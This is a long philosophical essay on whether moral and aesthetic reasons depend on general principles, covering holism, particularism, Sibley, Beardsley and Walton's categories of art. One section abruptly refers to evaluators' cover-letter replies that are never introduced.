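Atomists such as Russ Shafer-Landau and Brad Hooker suspect that the holist's examples show only that some reasons outweigh others. The cruel joke's humour may still count slightly in its favour, but the cruelty outweighs it. Väyrynen thinks that examples alone cannot settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about what each example shows. The bedside case looks harder for atomists, because a funnier remark there is worse. But they can answer that the reason against the remark is the pain it will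 cause, and that pain counts against an action in every case.

Other atomists say that holists describe reasons incompletely. For Hooker and Joseph Raz, the whole reason to keep a promise includes the facts that nobody extracted it by force or fraud, that the promised act is permissible, and so on. This complete reason does not vary from case to case. Dancy replies that my promise counts in favour of my acting, while the absence of duress only allows the promise to count. The added conditions guarantee that the description contains a reason, but Dancy sees no need for a reason to come with a guarantee.

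Roger Crisp offers a third defence of atomism. He allows that the moral relevance of most features varies from case to case, but holds that it depends on a core of virtues whose relevance never varies. Lying may sometimes be harmless, but honesty, generosity and justice always count in an action's favour. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this doesn't make it any better. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity describes a weaker particularism, on which some considerations vary in this way and others never do.

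### Can variable reasons follow principles?

Particularists have usually argued that if holism is true, no general principle can capture how reasons vary. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that a principle can include the variation, as in this example: "that one promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless the promise was given under deception or duress." Like Dancy, this principle treats the promise as the reason and the absence of deception or duress as a condition, but it is still general. McKeever and Ridge think Kant's ethics already has this structure. On their reading, the fact that an action would make someone happier counts in its favour if the action is consistent with the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

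Dancy concedes that holism and principles are logically compatible. But he argues that if nothing about reasons requires them to behave regularly, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents", and it would be odd for moral philosophers to devote themselves to finding accidents. McKeever and Ridge answer that whether the principles are accidental depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure that isn't malicious, then pleasure counts in some cases and not in others, as holism allows, and the principle describing this is no accident. This seems right as far as it goes, because holism is only the claim that reasons *can* vary, which leaves open how and why they do.

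McKeever and Ridge also argue directly that the list of conditions must be finite. People sometimes know that a particular action is wrong, as particularists agree. This knowledge requires sensitivity to whatever makes the action wrong and, if holism is true, to the enablers and disablers. If these were endless, nobody with a limited mind could reliably tell whether a reason still held. So there must be finitely many, working in regular ways, and a full set of principles could in theory list them. This argument may set too high a standard for knowledge. Mark Schroeder objects that we regularly gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles. Others object that a wise person could be reliable in ordinary life and still go wrong in completely new circumstances, so there may be conditions she isn't sensitive to.

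### Berker's objection

Particularists usually deny both that principles determine what the reasons are in a given case and that a formula determines how those reasons combine into a verdict. Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that anyone who denies both claims no longer has a clear idea of what a reason is.

He starts by distinguishing three levels. Ordinary facts about an action determine the reasons for and against it, and those reasons, with their weights, determine whether it is right. The *combinatorial function* takes all the reasons in a situation and gives the verdict. Particularists say nobody could write this function down in any finite form.

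Berker asks what it could then mean to call a feature a reason for an action. It cannot mean that the feature would settle the matter if it were the only relevant one, because then a feature that is a reason in one case would be a reason in every case, which holism denies. (Dancy also rejects this definition, which he compares to measuring a footballer's contribution by imagining the match with nobody else on the field.) It also cannot mean that the action would be less right without the feature. Dancy thinks the fact that I would be helping a friend may be a reason to help, even if helping someone who wasn't a friend would have been better still.

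There remains the ordinary idea that a reason "counts in favour" of an action. Berker uses simple algebra to show that this idea also limits how reasons can combine. Let r₁ and r₂ stand for two reasons, with a positive number for a reason in favour and a negative number for a reason against, and let t be the total in favour of the action. If t = r₁ + r₂, each reason's contribution is obvious. The formula can be more complicated. If t = r₁³ + r₂, a reason against still lowers the total, because the cube of a negative number is negative. But if t = r₁² + r₂, a first reason of −3 adds 9 to the total, so the supposed reason against the action helps to make it right. And if t = r₁ × r₂, whether a reason in favour helps or harms the action's case depends on the sign of the other reason.

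"Counting in favour" therefore makes sense only if reasons for an action always raise the total and reasons against it always lower it, a property that Berker calls *quasi-additivity*. Most possible functions for combining reasons into a total lack this property. Particularists say they cannot state the function, so Berker doubts that they are entitled to assume it is quasi-additive. He suggests that they might do better to stop talking about separate reasons and say the whole situation makes an action right. But then they could no longer argue for their view from claims about how separate reasons work.

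In *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, Lechler (2012) replies that a particularist can know how a reason counts in one case without knowing the whole function that combines reasons. Suppose we add up the reasons in some situations but count reasons against double in others, and no finite rule separates the two kinds of situation. A reason against still lowers the total in every situation, even though nobody could write the function down.

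Berker had already warned that a patchwork of well-behaved functions may not be well behaved itself. Suppose we add the weights of the two reasons, but subtract 500 whenever the first weighs exactly 10. A first reason of weight 9 then raises the total by 9, while one of weight 10 lowers it by 490. Lechler accepts the arithmetic but points out that particularists need not allow that kind of patchwork.

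A greater difficulty is that Dancy himself says that adding a reason against something can improve the case for it. He illustrates this with the old joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Lechler finds this unconvincing, because small portions of terrible food are no drawback, and offers a better example. You dislike bad musicians, and you mildly dislike folk music. You then learn that the bad musicians at a certain bar play folk, and you mind going there less, because you can tolerate bad playing in that genre. Considered simply as a reason, the fact that the music is folk still counts against going. But it also weakens the other reason against going, and this second effect is larger.

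Lechler's reply shows that particularists can still talk about reasons. But it relies on separating a feature's direct contribution from its effects on other reasons, and keeping the direct contribution regular. So particularists must accept at least one general truth about how reasons combine, though it has far too little content to guide action.

### Could anyone learn a concept with no pattern?

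Particularism also has to allow that people can learn moral words. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) begin with how descriptive facts change our moral verdicts. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the action wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again.

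Their argument that such changes must follow a pattern runs roughly as follows:

1. Descriptive facts fix which actions are right, since actions that are alike in every descriptive respect are morally alike.
2. We learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases.
3. We could do this only if the right actions had something in common, at the level of description, for us to pick up from the examples.
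4. So there is such a pattern, and a statement of it would be a moral principle.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. If a word applied to a list of objects drawn at random, someone could memorize the first hundred and still have no idea whether it applied to the next one. If right actions had no more in common than those objects, moral education would be impossible.

One particularist answer is that right actions have something in common, but only at the level of value. On this view, morality is *shapeless* with respect to the natural world, meaning that someone who listed the right actions in purely descriptive terms would see nothing in common among them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that a word must apply to things because of how they are. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu argues that this objection is less compelling than it looks, but does not claim to prove that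 morality is shapeless.

Dancy compares moral understanding to knowing how to use the word "and". The word usually joins two claims, but it works differently in "two and two make four", in "the smoke rose higher and higher", and in "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker knows a range of uses with no core meaning and recognizes new ones. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows the kinds of difference it can make. The comparison shows that people can master a varied concept without a definition, but not that the variety is patternless. A grammarian describing the uses of "and" would expect to find regularities.

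In 1999 Dancy gave another answer, that people may learn right from wrong in a similar way to artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples without being given rules. From 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this idea by training small networks on moral cases. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) describes a later version with eight input units, 24 "hidden" units in the middle and a single output. In each case Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive or a consequence attached. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible, while killing in self-defence to save many innocent lives is permissible. The network learned to sort such cases without any stated principle.

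Guarini then examined how the hidden units represented 326 cases. In one of them, Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that others have imposed on her, and so escapes nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classed this as impermissible, as it had been trained to do. But its internal representation of the case was closer, by a statistical measure of distance, to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini argues that escaping the burden and the invasion of privacy pulled the case towards permissibility, although the killing outweighed them in the final answer. He concludes that contributory principles, much like Ross's, help describe what the network had learned.

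So the experiment supports only part of Dancy's suggestion. A learner can do without *stated* rules, but Guarini chose the cases and the correct answers, and a network can extend its training to new cases only if those answers have some regularity. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini asks whether the regularities are "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough to take in. A particularist could grant that there is always some pattern but deny that it is surveyable. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument does not rule this out, since a pattern that a person can pick up from examples may still be too complicated for anyone to write down.

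### Default reasons and principles with exceptions

Some philosophers accept holism but think it misses something. If any feature can be a reason in the right circumstances, killing seems to have no deeper moral importance than the colour of one's shoelaces. Margaret Little, herself a particularist, worries that this would "flatten the moral landscape".

A common remedy is to treat some features as *default reasons*, which count unless something stops them. The badness of pain needs no further explanation, but if a pain isn't bad, something must explain why. The colour of a shoelace, by contrast, matters only if something makes it matter, such as a promise to wear black. Dancy himself accepts default reasons, which let him explain how moral experience can guide judgment without committing him to exceptionless principles.

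Little and Mark Lance go further and defend general moral claims that have exceptions. They think "lying is wrong" is true in the way "tigers have stripes" is true, even though some tigers have none. The claim describes what holds in normal or privileged conditions. Lying to a murderer who is looking for your friend falls outside those conditions, and so does bluffing in a game where deception is part of the fun. In the game, nothing has to outweigh the wrongness of lying, because the reason for the rule against lying doesn't apply there.

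Väyrynen defends *hedged* principles, which also permit exceptions but have to explain them. "Breaking promises is wrong except when it isn't" is a worthless hedge because it doesn't explain the exceptions. Väyrynen illustrates a better one with a policy that is bad because it makes people's well-being more unequal. Inequality may matter because it is unfair. If so, unfairness also explains the exceptions, since inequality that involves no unfairness may not be bad at all. The principle doesn't need to list every possible exception, because it identifies what the reason and its conditions both depend on.

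Although Little and Lance call themselves particularists and Väyrynen is a generalist, all three accept generalizations that have exceptions but still explain moral verdicts. They disagree about whether there must be a deeper account of why the normal cases are normal. Väyrynen's answer seems preferable where such an account is available, because the term "normal conditions" does not by itself specify which conditions are normal.

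### Conciseness and its conditions

The evaluator of the two cover letter replies preferred Reply A "because it is more concise". A holist would say that brevity counts in A's favour only because A has something useful to say. Reply C is just as short, but brevity doesn't make its three sentences of empty praise any better. The evaluator didn't mention this enabling condition, and we can ask whether the omission undermines the reason, even if brevity is only a small part of what makes A better.

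For Dancy, "it is more concise" is a complete reason to prefer A, given that A has something useful to say. A's usefulness is also a reason to prefer it, just as folk music in Lechler's example both counts against the bar and affects another reason. But A's usefulness is a separate reason, not a missing part of the reason about concision.

Raz and Hooker would call the evaluator's reason incomplete. On their view, the full reason is something like "A says what the applicant needs to know in few words". A Rossian atomist who thinks brevity always counts in favour of advice would disagree, since brevity would then have no enabling conditions to leave out. This atomist has to credit C's brevity as much as A's and say that C's emptiness outweighs it.

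McKeever, Ridge and Väyrynen can agree with Dancy that the evaluator has stated a complete reason, but they would add that she has not fully explained *why* it is a reason. McKeever and Ridge would look for a principle that lists the conditions under which brevity counts. Väyrynen would look for whatever makes brevity valuable in advice, perhaps that it helps the reader find and use what matters. That would explain why brevity is a merit in A but not in C.

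If brevity is a default reason in advice, as Little and Lance might say, the evaluator need not say more until someone points to an unusual feature of the case, such as C's emptiness. On nearly all of these views, brevity doesn't count in C's favour, so an evaluator who thought C better than B "because it is more concise" would be giving a wrong reason. Only the atomist who thinks brevity always counts would accept it as a reason, though perhaps a very weak one.

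## Do critics' reasons for praising or faulting a work depend on general principles?

Generalists and particularists disagree about art criticism as well as ethics. A short review by the American critic Clement Greenberg makes a good test case. In 1943 the Museum of Modern Art in New York acquired Piet Mondrian's late painting *Broadway Boogie Woogie*, and Greenberg judged it "something a little less than a masterpiece". He wrote that its chequered lines of small squares produce a staccato rhythm that suggests jazz, but that the square pattern and the white ground contain this rhythm too easily. In his view, the rhythm hardly ever comes close to breaking out and unbalancing the picture, so the painting achieves its final order against little resistance. Cross, in *Art Criticism as Practical Reasoning*, quotes the review as a small example of nearly everything critics do.

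Greenberg seems to be arguing for his verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) gives the form that such an argument would take, where p is some feature of a work:

1. Works with p are better for having it.
2. This work has p.
3. So this work is better for having it.

For a fault, "worse" replaces "better". Critics usually state only the second step. The first step is a general principle. If no such principle is true, the critic's reason either supports the verdict in some other way or doesn't support it.

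Strahovnik (2004), in *The Riddle of Aesthetic Principles*, takes a statement of the problem from Oliver Conolly and Bashshar Haydar. Three claims each seem plausible but cannot all be true: critics give reasons for their verdicts, reasons depend on principles, and criticism has no principles. Generalists reject the third claim, and particularists reject the second. Someone could also reject the first and deny that critics give reasons for their verdicts, as the philosopher who did most to start the modern debate came close to doing.

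### Isenberg's directions for perceiving

In "Critical Communication" (1949), Arnold Isenberg argued that the first step of the argument is never acceptable when p is a purely descriptive feature. His example was a remark by the art historian Ludwig Goldscheider about the wavelike contour that the figures form in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. The remark seems to count in the painting's favour, but nobody believes that wavelike contours make paintings better in general. Isenberg claimed that there is no description in the history of criticism of which we would say beforehand that we will like the work more if it is true. Cross gives the example of flatness, which Greenberg valued in Mondrian's paintings but which would be a liability in a sculpture by Donald Judd.

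The British philosopher Frank Sibley thought Isenberg's claim, as worded, "highly questionable". Someone who loves ships may know beforehand that she will like a painting more if it has a ship in it, without thinking that the ship makes the painting better. So Isenberg's point still holds if we restate it as a claim about merit.

According to Isenberg, Goldscheider was giving "directions for perceiving" rather than relying on a principle. The word "wavelike" fits countless outlines, most of them dull. But a reader who looks at the El Greco with the word in mind picks out certain details, groups the figures in a certain way and sees a quality that the word itself does not convey. The remark succeeds when the critic and the reader see the same thing.

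This is a fair description of much criticism. *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) lists the methods critics use to make people see. They point out details a viewer may have missed, such as the tiny figure of Icarus in Bruegel's painting, or details whose purpose the viewer may have missed, such as the ploughman who keeps working as Icarus falls. They also name the quality outright, suggest that the picture would have fallen flat if a yellow had been lighter, repeat themselves, gesture, and use similes. *A Kantian Theory of Art Criticism* (Tuna, 2016) quotes Arthur Danto on Joan Mitchell's painting *George Went Swimming at Barnes Hole, but It Got Too Cold*. Danto describes its whitish areas as climbing the canvas like broken ice, which may help a viewer who had seen only white paint to see the cold in the picture.

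A direction is neither true nor false, but it can be bad. "Turn left at the church" is no use if there is no church, or if the road on the left goes to the wrong place. Similarly, Goldscheider's remark would have been mistaken if the figures formed no such contour, and pointless if following the contour revealed nothing more. A direction is harder to judge when people who follow it do see something new, but what they see does not belong to the work.

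Cross describes a critic, T. J. Clark, who worried about this. Clark spent months looking at Poussin's *Landscape with a Man Killed by a Snake*. One morning he was struck by the thought that the outstretched hands of a woman in the picture were his mother's, both gentle and terrifying. The association was sincere and had deep roots, but when Clark asked whether it fitted the woman's pose, her expression and her place in the picture as a whole, he decided that it did not. A less scrupulous writer might have persuaded all his readers to see the hands that way. They would have shared his vision, which Isenberg says is the aim of criticism, but by Clark's standard they would have been misled.

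So a correct direction has to lead us to a quality the work really has, and lead us there in the right way. Cross points out that a blow on the head or a special pair of glasses might change what we see without giving us any reason to see it that way. Robert Hopkins tries to defend Isenberg on this point by arguing that one perception can support another, much as premises support a conclusion. For example, seeing how delicate the figures in a Botticelli are may support seeing the picture as prissy. On this account, the critic who points out the delicacy is reasoning with us, even though we see the conclusion rather than accept it as a statement. Cross doubts that Hopkins has shown how this differs from merely causing the second perception.

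Philosophers also disagree about what it is for a work to really have such a quality, much as they do about taste. Tuna writes that Isenberg and Sibley treat aesthetic qualities as real and perceptible. Alan Goldman thinks instead that equally sensitive and well-educated critics can give different but equally appropriate evaluations of the same work because their temperaments differ. If Goldman is right, a direction may be correct for only some viewers.

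Isenberg's account explains only part of Greenberg's review. When Greenberg writes "too easily contained," he directs the viewer to follow the broken lines across the canvas and notice whether they ever strain against the grid. A viewer who does this and finds the whole surface flickering out of control has grounds for saying that Greenberg misdescribed it. But Greenberg also thinks the picture is *worse* because the grid holds so easily. Another viewer could see exactly what he saw and be delighted by it, and Isenberg's account doesn't explain what would be wrong with her delight or his complaint.

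### Sibley's three levels

Sibley separated two questions that Isenberg had treated as one. In *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (2001), he distinguishes non-aesthetic judgments, aesthetic judgments and verdicts. Anyone with normal eyes and ears can make the non-aesthetic judgment that a vase is pale or that a play's action takes one day, but it takes some sensitivity to make the aesthetic judgment that the vase is delicate or the play tightly knit. Many of the words used in aesthetic judgments, such as "graceful" and "garish", both describe and evaluate a thing. Philosophers call such words *thick terms*.

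Greenberg's review has all three levels. He describes lines of small squares on a white ground, identifies aesthetic qualities in the staccato rhythm and its easy containment, and gives the verdict "a little less than a masterpiece". He wrongly called the squares orange. The lines are mostly yellow, with small blocks of red, blue and grey. His complaint is about the rhythm, so it probably still holds, but on Sibley's view one can't be sure without looking, because a small change in colour may alter the aesthetic quality completely.

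Sibley argued that no rule leads from description to aesthetic quality. He compared "delicate" with "intelligent". Being good at chess doesn't prove that someone is intelligent, but it can only count in favour of saying so, and with enough similar abilities, nobody can deny it. By contrast, a listener can still wonder whether a vase is delicate however fully someone describes it as pale, slim and gently curved, because anaemic or insipid things can have those features too. Regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and the shade that makes one picture delicate may be the only thing that stops another from being delicate.

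Some concepts follow rules that allow exceptions. In law, an offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud or duress defeats it. Sibley denies that aesthetic terms work even this way, because a vase can have all the features typical of grace and none of the opposite ones, yet be characterless rather than graceful. He allows only negative rules and a few marginal exceptions. For example, a picture made entirely of very pale blue and grey cannot be garish, and within a given range of glassware, thinner pieces may always be more delicate.

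Sibley also imagines a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. The man works out some generalizations about delicate things by careful observation, and he often says what a sensitive person would say. Sibley thinks the man is only guessing, because a slight change in an object could make his generalizations fail without warning. We could also tell him that a clumsy object was delicate, and "explain" why, and he would have no way of knowing that we were deceiving him.

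This shows convincingly that following such rules is no substitute for seeing, but it is less clear whether it shows that there are no rules. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument that "right" must follow some pattern seems to apply to "delicate" too, though the pattern may be too complicated to write down. Sibley denied that the lack of rules was just a matter of extreme complexity, but his examples seem to support only the weaker claim that nobody can state or use the rules.

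On his account, a critic who cites a descriptive feature is usually explaining where an aesthetic quality comes from, not proving that the work has it. He noticed that critics say a poem's strength is "due to" its metre or that converging lines "give" a picture its unity. Greenberg likewise says that the lines of squares "produce" a staccato rhythm. Such an explanation can be wrong even if the work has the quality. If the rhythm came from the colours, and would remain if the squares merged into continuous lines, Greenberg would have perceived the rhythm correctly but misidentified its source.

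Sibley is a kind of generalist about the step from aesthetic qualities to verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for him "it is good because it is comic" makes sense as it stands, while "it is good because it is yellow", or because it lasts twelve minutes, needs further explanation. Grace, balance and dramatic intensity are merits in the same way as being comic. Jovanović (2015), in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*, calls these merit-properties and says that they are inherently positive. Garishness and sentimentality are inherently negative.

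A merit can still become a defect in a given work. Sibley thought the qualities of a work affect one another, so its value isn't the sum of their separate values. Very funny scenes in an intense tragedy, for example, may ruin it by releasing the tension. A critic who then faults the play for being funny has a good reason, but must explain how the humor harms it, whereas a critic who praises a farce for being funny needn't explain further. In this respect Sibley's merits resemble the default reasons of moral philosophy.

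It is hard to say whether Sibley is a generalist or a particularist. Bergqvist's *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All* (2010) separates the dispute about principles from the dispute about holism and concludes that the usual classification of Sibley as a generalist is mistaken. The reply, *Why Sibley Is (Probably) Not a Particularist After All* (2011), accepts that Sibley shares many of Jonathan Dancy's views but denies that this makes him uncontroversially a particularist.

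Conolly and Haydar think Sibley conceded too much. According to Strahovnik, they hold that elegance, depth and other such qualities are always merits in a work. Strahovnik replies by citing a critic who praised Andrzej Stasiuk's novel *Nine* for combining lyrical sentimentality with brutal description, both of which people usually consider faults. He also suspects that elegance seems to be a merit everywhere only because calling a work elegant already expresses some approval. That seems right, and it makes the principle "elegance is a merit" safe from counterexamples but not very useful, because the principle doesn't help a critic decide whether a building is elegant or merely bare.

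### Beardsley's three canons

Monroe Beardsley, whose *Aesthetics* appeared in 1958, thought criticism could have principles with more content. Avcı (2022), in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments*, explains that Beardsley first ruled out two common kinds of reason. He held that we can't call a work good because it fulfils the artist's intention, since the intention may not have been worth fulfilling. Calling a work moving describes its effect on the audience but doesn't identify what in the work moved them. For Beardsley, good reasons cite features of the work itself.

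Monroe Beardsley accepted that a feature can be a merit in one work and not in another. Exact perspective, for example, is a merit in a Rembrandt etching, but a Cézanne still life is better without it. He thought, however, that every merit counts as one because it contributes to a work's unity, complexity or intensity, and he called the principles that make these three qualities merits the General Canons. A critic may therefore fault a play for covering thirty years because the long span makes it less unified, even though there is nothing wrong with thirty years as such.

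Commentators differ on how strictly Beardsley meant this. Avcı takes the canons to be general tendencies. Jovanović, relying on a 1962 paper, says that for Beardsley the three qualities always contribute to a work's value, so an increase in one improves the work as long as the other two do not decrease. Sibley objected that even these three may make a work worse in combination with its other qualities.

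Greenberg's review supports Beardsley against Isenberg, who supposed that critics do not rely on general principles. Greenberg explicitly states such a principle when he says that almost the simplest way to account for a great work is that it combines the maximum of diversity with the maximum of unity possible to that diversity. He then says that *Broadway Boogie Woogie* falls short because it lacks diversity.

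But Greenberg preferred Mondrian's earlier paintings, which he described elsewhere as made of crisscrossing black lines and coloured rectangles that seem "hardly enough to make a picture out of". By any ordinary count, *Broadway Boogie Woogie* has more variety than those pictures, but he faults it for having too little. He could answer that he meant the amount of real opposition among the parts, and that a few black lines can supply more of it than hundreds of little squares. But we can tell how much real opposition a picture contains only by looking at it and judging, and by then we have mostly judged whether it is good.

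Peters (2005), in *Evaluative Standards in Art Criticism*, raises a dilemma of this kind for Beardsley. In their late works, Beethoven and Schubert reduced and simplified their musical material, and some passages are better because they aren't complex. If "complexity" has its plain meaning, complexity isn't always a merit. If we say the simple passages have complexity at a higher level, we seem to be using the word to mean whatever makes the music good.

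Beardsley chose these three qualities because he thought aesthetic objects have a function, as tools do. He took that function to be producing aesthetic experience, which he described as itself unified, complex and intense. If he was right, the canons do not depend on a survey of successful works. But a reader who doubts that good art must be unified will probably also doubt that the experience of it must be unified.

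### Principles for kinds of work, and tendencies

Later generalists tried to avoid counterexamples by weakening the first step. Stephen Davies limits it to a type of work. Some features may improve every Italian Renaissance painting, every romantic symphony or every Hollywood Western, even if no feature improves every work of art. The critic can still argue deductively. John Bender keeps the principles general but claims only that works with p *tend* to be better for having it, so on his view the critic argues inductively.

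The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a weakness in each proposal. Davies's principles will have fewer counterexamples than Isenberg's, but a deductive argument needs a principle with none. Davies gives no reason to think that narrowing the type eliminates them all. If we narrowed it as far as "paintings just like *Broadway Boogie Woogie*", we would be talking about one painting again rather than stating a principle.

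A single exception can't refute the tendencies Bender describes. But those tendencies support only conclusions about what is probable, and critics don't present their verdicts as probable. Greenberg's readers would have suspected that he hadn't seen the painting if he had written that it was very likely a little less than a masterpiece.

The encyclopedia also raises an objection to both proposals. A critic who argues from a principle to a verdict must first be able to establish the principle. Nobody has given a promising account of how she could do this by reflecting on the nature of art, so presumably she does it by observing that works with p are good. But then she must already be able to tell that works are good without using the principle. It is unclear why she would infer what she can judge directly, especially when the principle is no more reliable than the observations behind it.

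The last point is too strong. A generalization from many judgments can be more reliable than any one of them, because passing moods and lapses of attention cancel out. Hume's rules for correcting bad critics had a similar use. Someone who finds a symphony tedious, although it has every feature she has admired in others, has some reason to suspect that she is tired. But this only gives her a reason to listen again. If she is wide awake the second time and still finds the symphony tedious, she has to revise or abandon the principle.

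The objection also applies to principles as guides, not as standards. Davies could be right that there are truths about what improves a romantic symphony even if every competent critic judges symphonies by ear. But generalists would then need another argument that such truths exist, because they could no longer point to how critics reason.

### Criticism as advice about what to do

Cross argues that critics' reasons more often support an action than a belief about how good the work is. The writers discussed so far all assumed that such reasons, if they are reasons at all, support a belief. Cross draws on Paul Ziff, who held that a painting is good if looking at it in some way is worthwhile for its own sake, and that a critic's reason is a fact about the painting that makes it so. The worthwhile way of looking differs between paintings. Ziff advised attending to balanced masses in Venetian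 paintings, which have hardly any contours, and to contours in Florentine ones. On this view, Goldscheider's remark about the El Greco is a reason to follow the wave with one's eye.

Cross extends the idea beyond looking. A critic who points out the rich inner lives of George Eliot's characters gives us a reason to empathize with them, perhaps to deepen our moral understanding. Cross's best example is John Berger's account of *Snowstorm*, Turner's painting of a steamboat in a blizzard. Berger says that if we let the shapes and colours absorb us, we find ourselves at the centre of the storm, with no near and far. He contrasts this with older landscapes that unfold in front of the viewer. Everyone already thinks *Snowstorm* is good, so Berger's account is useful for showing readers how to engage with the painting rather than for establishing its quality.

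Cross's view that critics give reasons for action explains why people read criticism of *Hamlet*, and why a reason may be good for one person and not another. Evidence that an opera is good is normally evidence for everybody, but a feature of *Tristan und Isolde* may give a lifelong Wagnerian a reason to listen in a way that would not benefit a newcomer. The view also avoids Isenberg's problem, because reasons for action need not be premises in a deduction. Cross adopts Dancy's idea that practical reasoning means working out which features of a situation matter and how.

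Hopkins objects that the critic wants to make us aware of what the work is truly like, not to maximize our enjoyment. A comedian could show us how to get great pleasure from an aria by finding it ridiculous, but we would not call that criticism. Cross replies that a critic's reasons must be connected with appreciating the work as an artwork, which also rules out recommending a painting because it is tasty. He admits he has no full account of which responses are appropriate. On his theory, a critic's reason is incorrect when the recommended way of engaging with the work isn't worthwhile, but without such an account the theory can't yet explain what is wrong with laughing at the aria.

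Fault-finding is harder for Cross to explain than praise. We can see what Berger wants us to do with the Turner, but it is unclear what the easy containment of Mondrian's rhythm gives us reason to do. It might be a reason to spend the afternoon with his earlier paintings instead. But that advice makes sense only if *Broadway Boogie Woogie* is the weaker picture, so here the reason for acting seems to depend on a reason for believing. Cross grants that reviews are a special case and that Greenberg was probably trying to support a verdict.

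### Judging a work as the wrong kind of thing

A critic's reason can be bad even if it describes the work accurately and explains the critic's honest response, because the critic may have mistaken the work for something it isn't. Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) imagines a society that has no painting but has an art form called *guernicas*. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface is moulded like a relief map, and each one has a different terrain. If people in this society saw Picasso's picture, they would take it for a perfectly flat guernica.

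Walton imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the shapes and colours of Picasso's *Guernica*. We find Picasso's painting violent and disturbing, but Walton thought people in that society would find it cold, lifeless or perhaps boring. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints, he explains that we take its flatness for granted, as we do in any painting, and respond to its shapes and colours. They would take the shapes and colours for granted and be struck by its flatness.

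Walton calls a feature *standard* for a category if it helps make a work a member of it, *contra-standard* if it tends to disqualify the work, and *variable* if it does neither. Flatness is standard for paintings and variable for guernicas. We mostly ignore standard features, so the category in which we perceive a work affects which aesthetic qualities we find in it.

Suppose a critic from that society says that *Guernica* is dull because it is so flat. The picture is flat and its flatness did bore him, so his justification meets the conditions of truth and operation. It fails the condition of support because *Guernica* is a painting, and flatness doesn't make a painting dull. Walton gave grounds for calling the critic wrong and not just different from us. Picasso meant *Guernica* to be a painting, and his society had an established category of paintings but not of guernicas. Fifty years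 later, in *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton restates the conclusion that works have the aesthetic properties they seem to have when people perceive them correctly.

Judging a work this way still depends on perception rather than inference. Walton thinks people learn to perceive works in a category mainly by encountering other works of that kind, and then usually do it without thinking. They may consult history to check that they have the right category, but they still have to look at the work. His categories therefore differ from Davies's types, which come with rules about what makes their members better. He also extends the idea to literature, where we read a text *as* a detective story or a nursery rhyme. Someone who faults a nursery rhyme for repeating itself makes the same sort of mistake as the critic of flat guernicas.

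Categories also help explain the case of late Beethoven. Peters suggests that complexity and simplicity can each be a merit because their value depends on how a work relates to other works. Simplicity can be a fine achievement when it concludes a tradition of increasingly elaborate music, but the same notes might be just thin if the composer had never heard of that tradition.

Judging a work can be harder when it fits several categories equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this difficulty for nature, to which Allen Carlson had applied Walton's theory. Carlson argued that we see whales as they are when we see them as mammals, not as fish. But a large Shetland pony looks lumbering when seen as a Shetland pony and charming when seen as a horse, and it is both. Malcolm Budd concludes that we have a freedom in appreciating nature that we lack with art, where we can appeal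 to what the artist intended.

*Broadway Boogie Woogie* suggests that art sometimes allows this freedom too. The picture is built entirely from right angles on a white ground, so it looks orderly compared with paintings in general, and Greenberg's "too easily contained" seems fair. But it looks busy next to Mondrian's earlier pictures, with their plain black lines, and a viewer may be surprised that the grid holds it together. Mondrian presumably intended it both as a painting and as a departure from his earlier ones, so we can't use his intentions to decide which comparison Greenberg should have made.

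## Which reasons are relevant to beauty, to tone and to helpfulness?

A critic who finds *Guernica* dull because it is flat is at least responding to a feature of the painting. Other reasons for a response have nothing to do with the object's merits. *Reasons Wrong and Right* (Sharadin, 2015) contrasts a person's generosity with an offer of payment as reasons to admire that person. Both count in favour of admiring them, and a large enough payment may count for more, but it doesn't make the person any more admirable.

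Philosophers call the payment a reason of the *wrong kind*. Something is clearly wrong with it, but it is hard to say what. The right kind of reason also depends on the kind of verdict. How quickly a mop cleans floors has a great deal to do with whether it is a good mop but little to do with whether it is beautiful.

### Value as what merits a response

The difficulty arose for the *fitting-attitude* account of value. An attitude is *fitting* when its object merits it, as admirable things merit admiration and funny things merit amusement. Kriegel, in *A Fitting-Attitude Approach to Aesthetic Value?*, divides the account into two claims. The first is that if something is valuable, it is fitting to have a favourable attitude towards it. The second is that the thing is valuable *because* the attitude is fitting. Few philosophers would dispute the first claim, but the second is controversial.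 Franz Brentano proposed an account of this sort in 1889, and T. M. Scanlon revived interest in it in 1998.

According to Kriegel, the account appeals to people who think that value makes no sense apart from how minds respond to things, but deny that something is good just because people approve of it. It also allows for many values, because there are many attitudes. Kriegel suggests that the beautiful merits a certain kind of delight and the sublime a certain kind of awe. There may be no overall aesthetic value that sums up the rest, just as a doctor can discuss your ailments but can't reduce your health to a single number.

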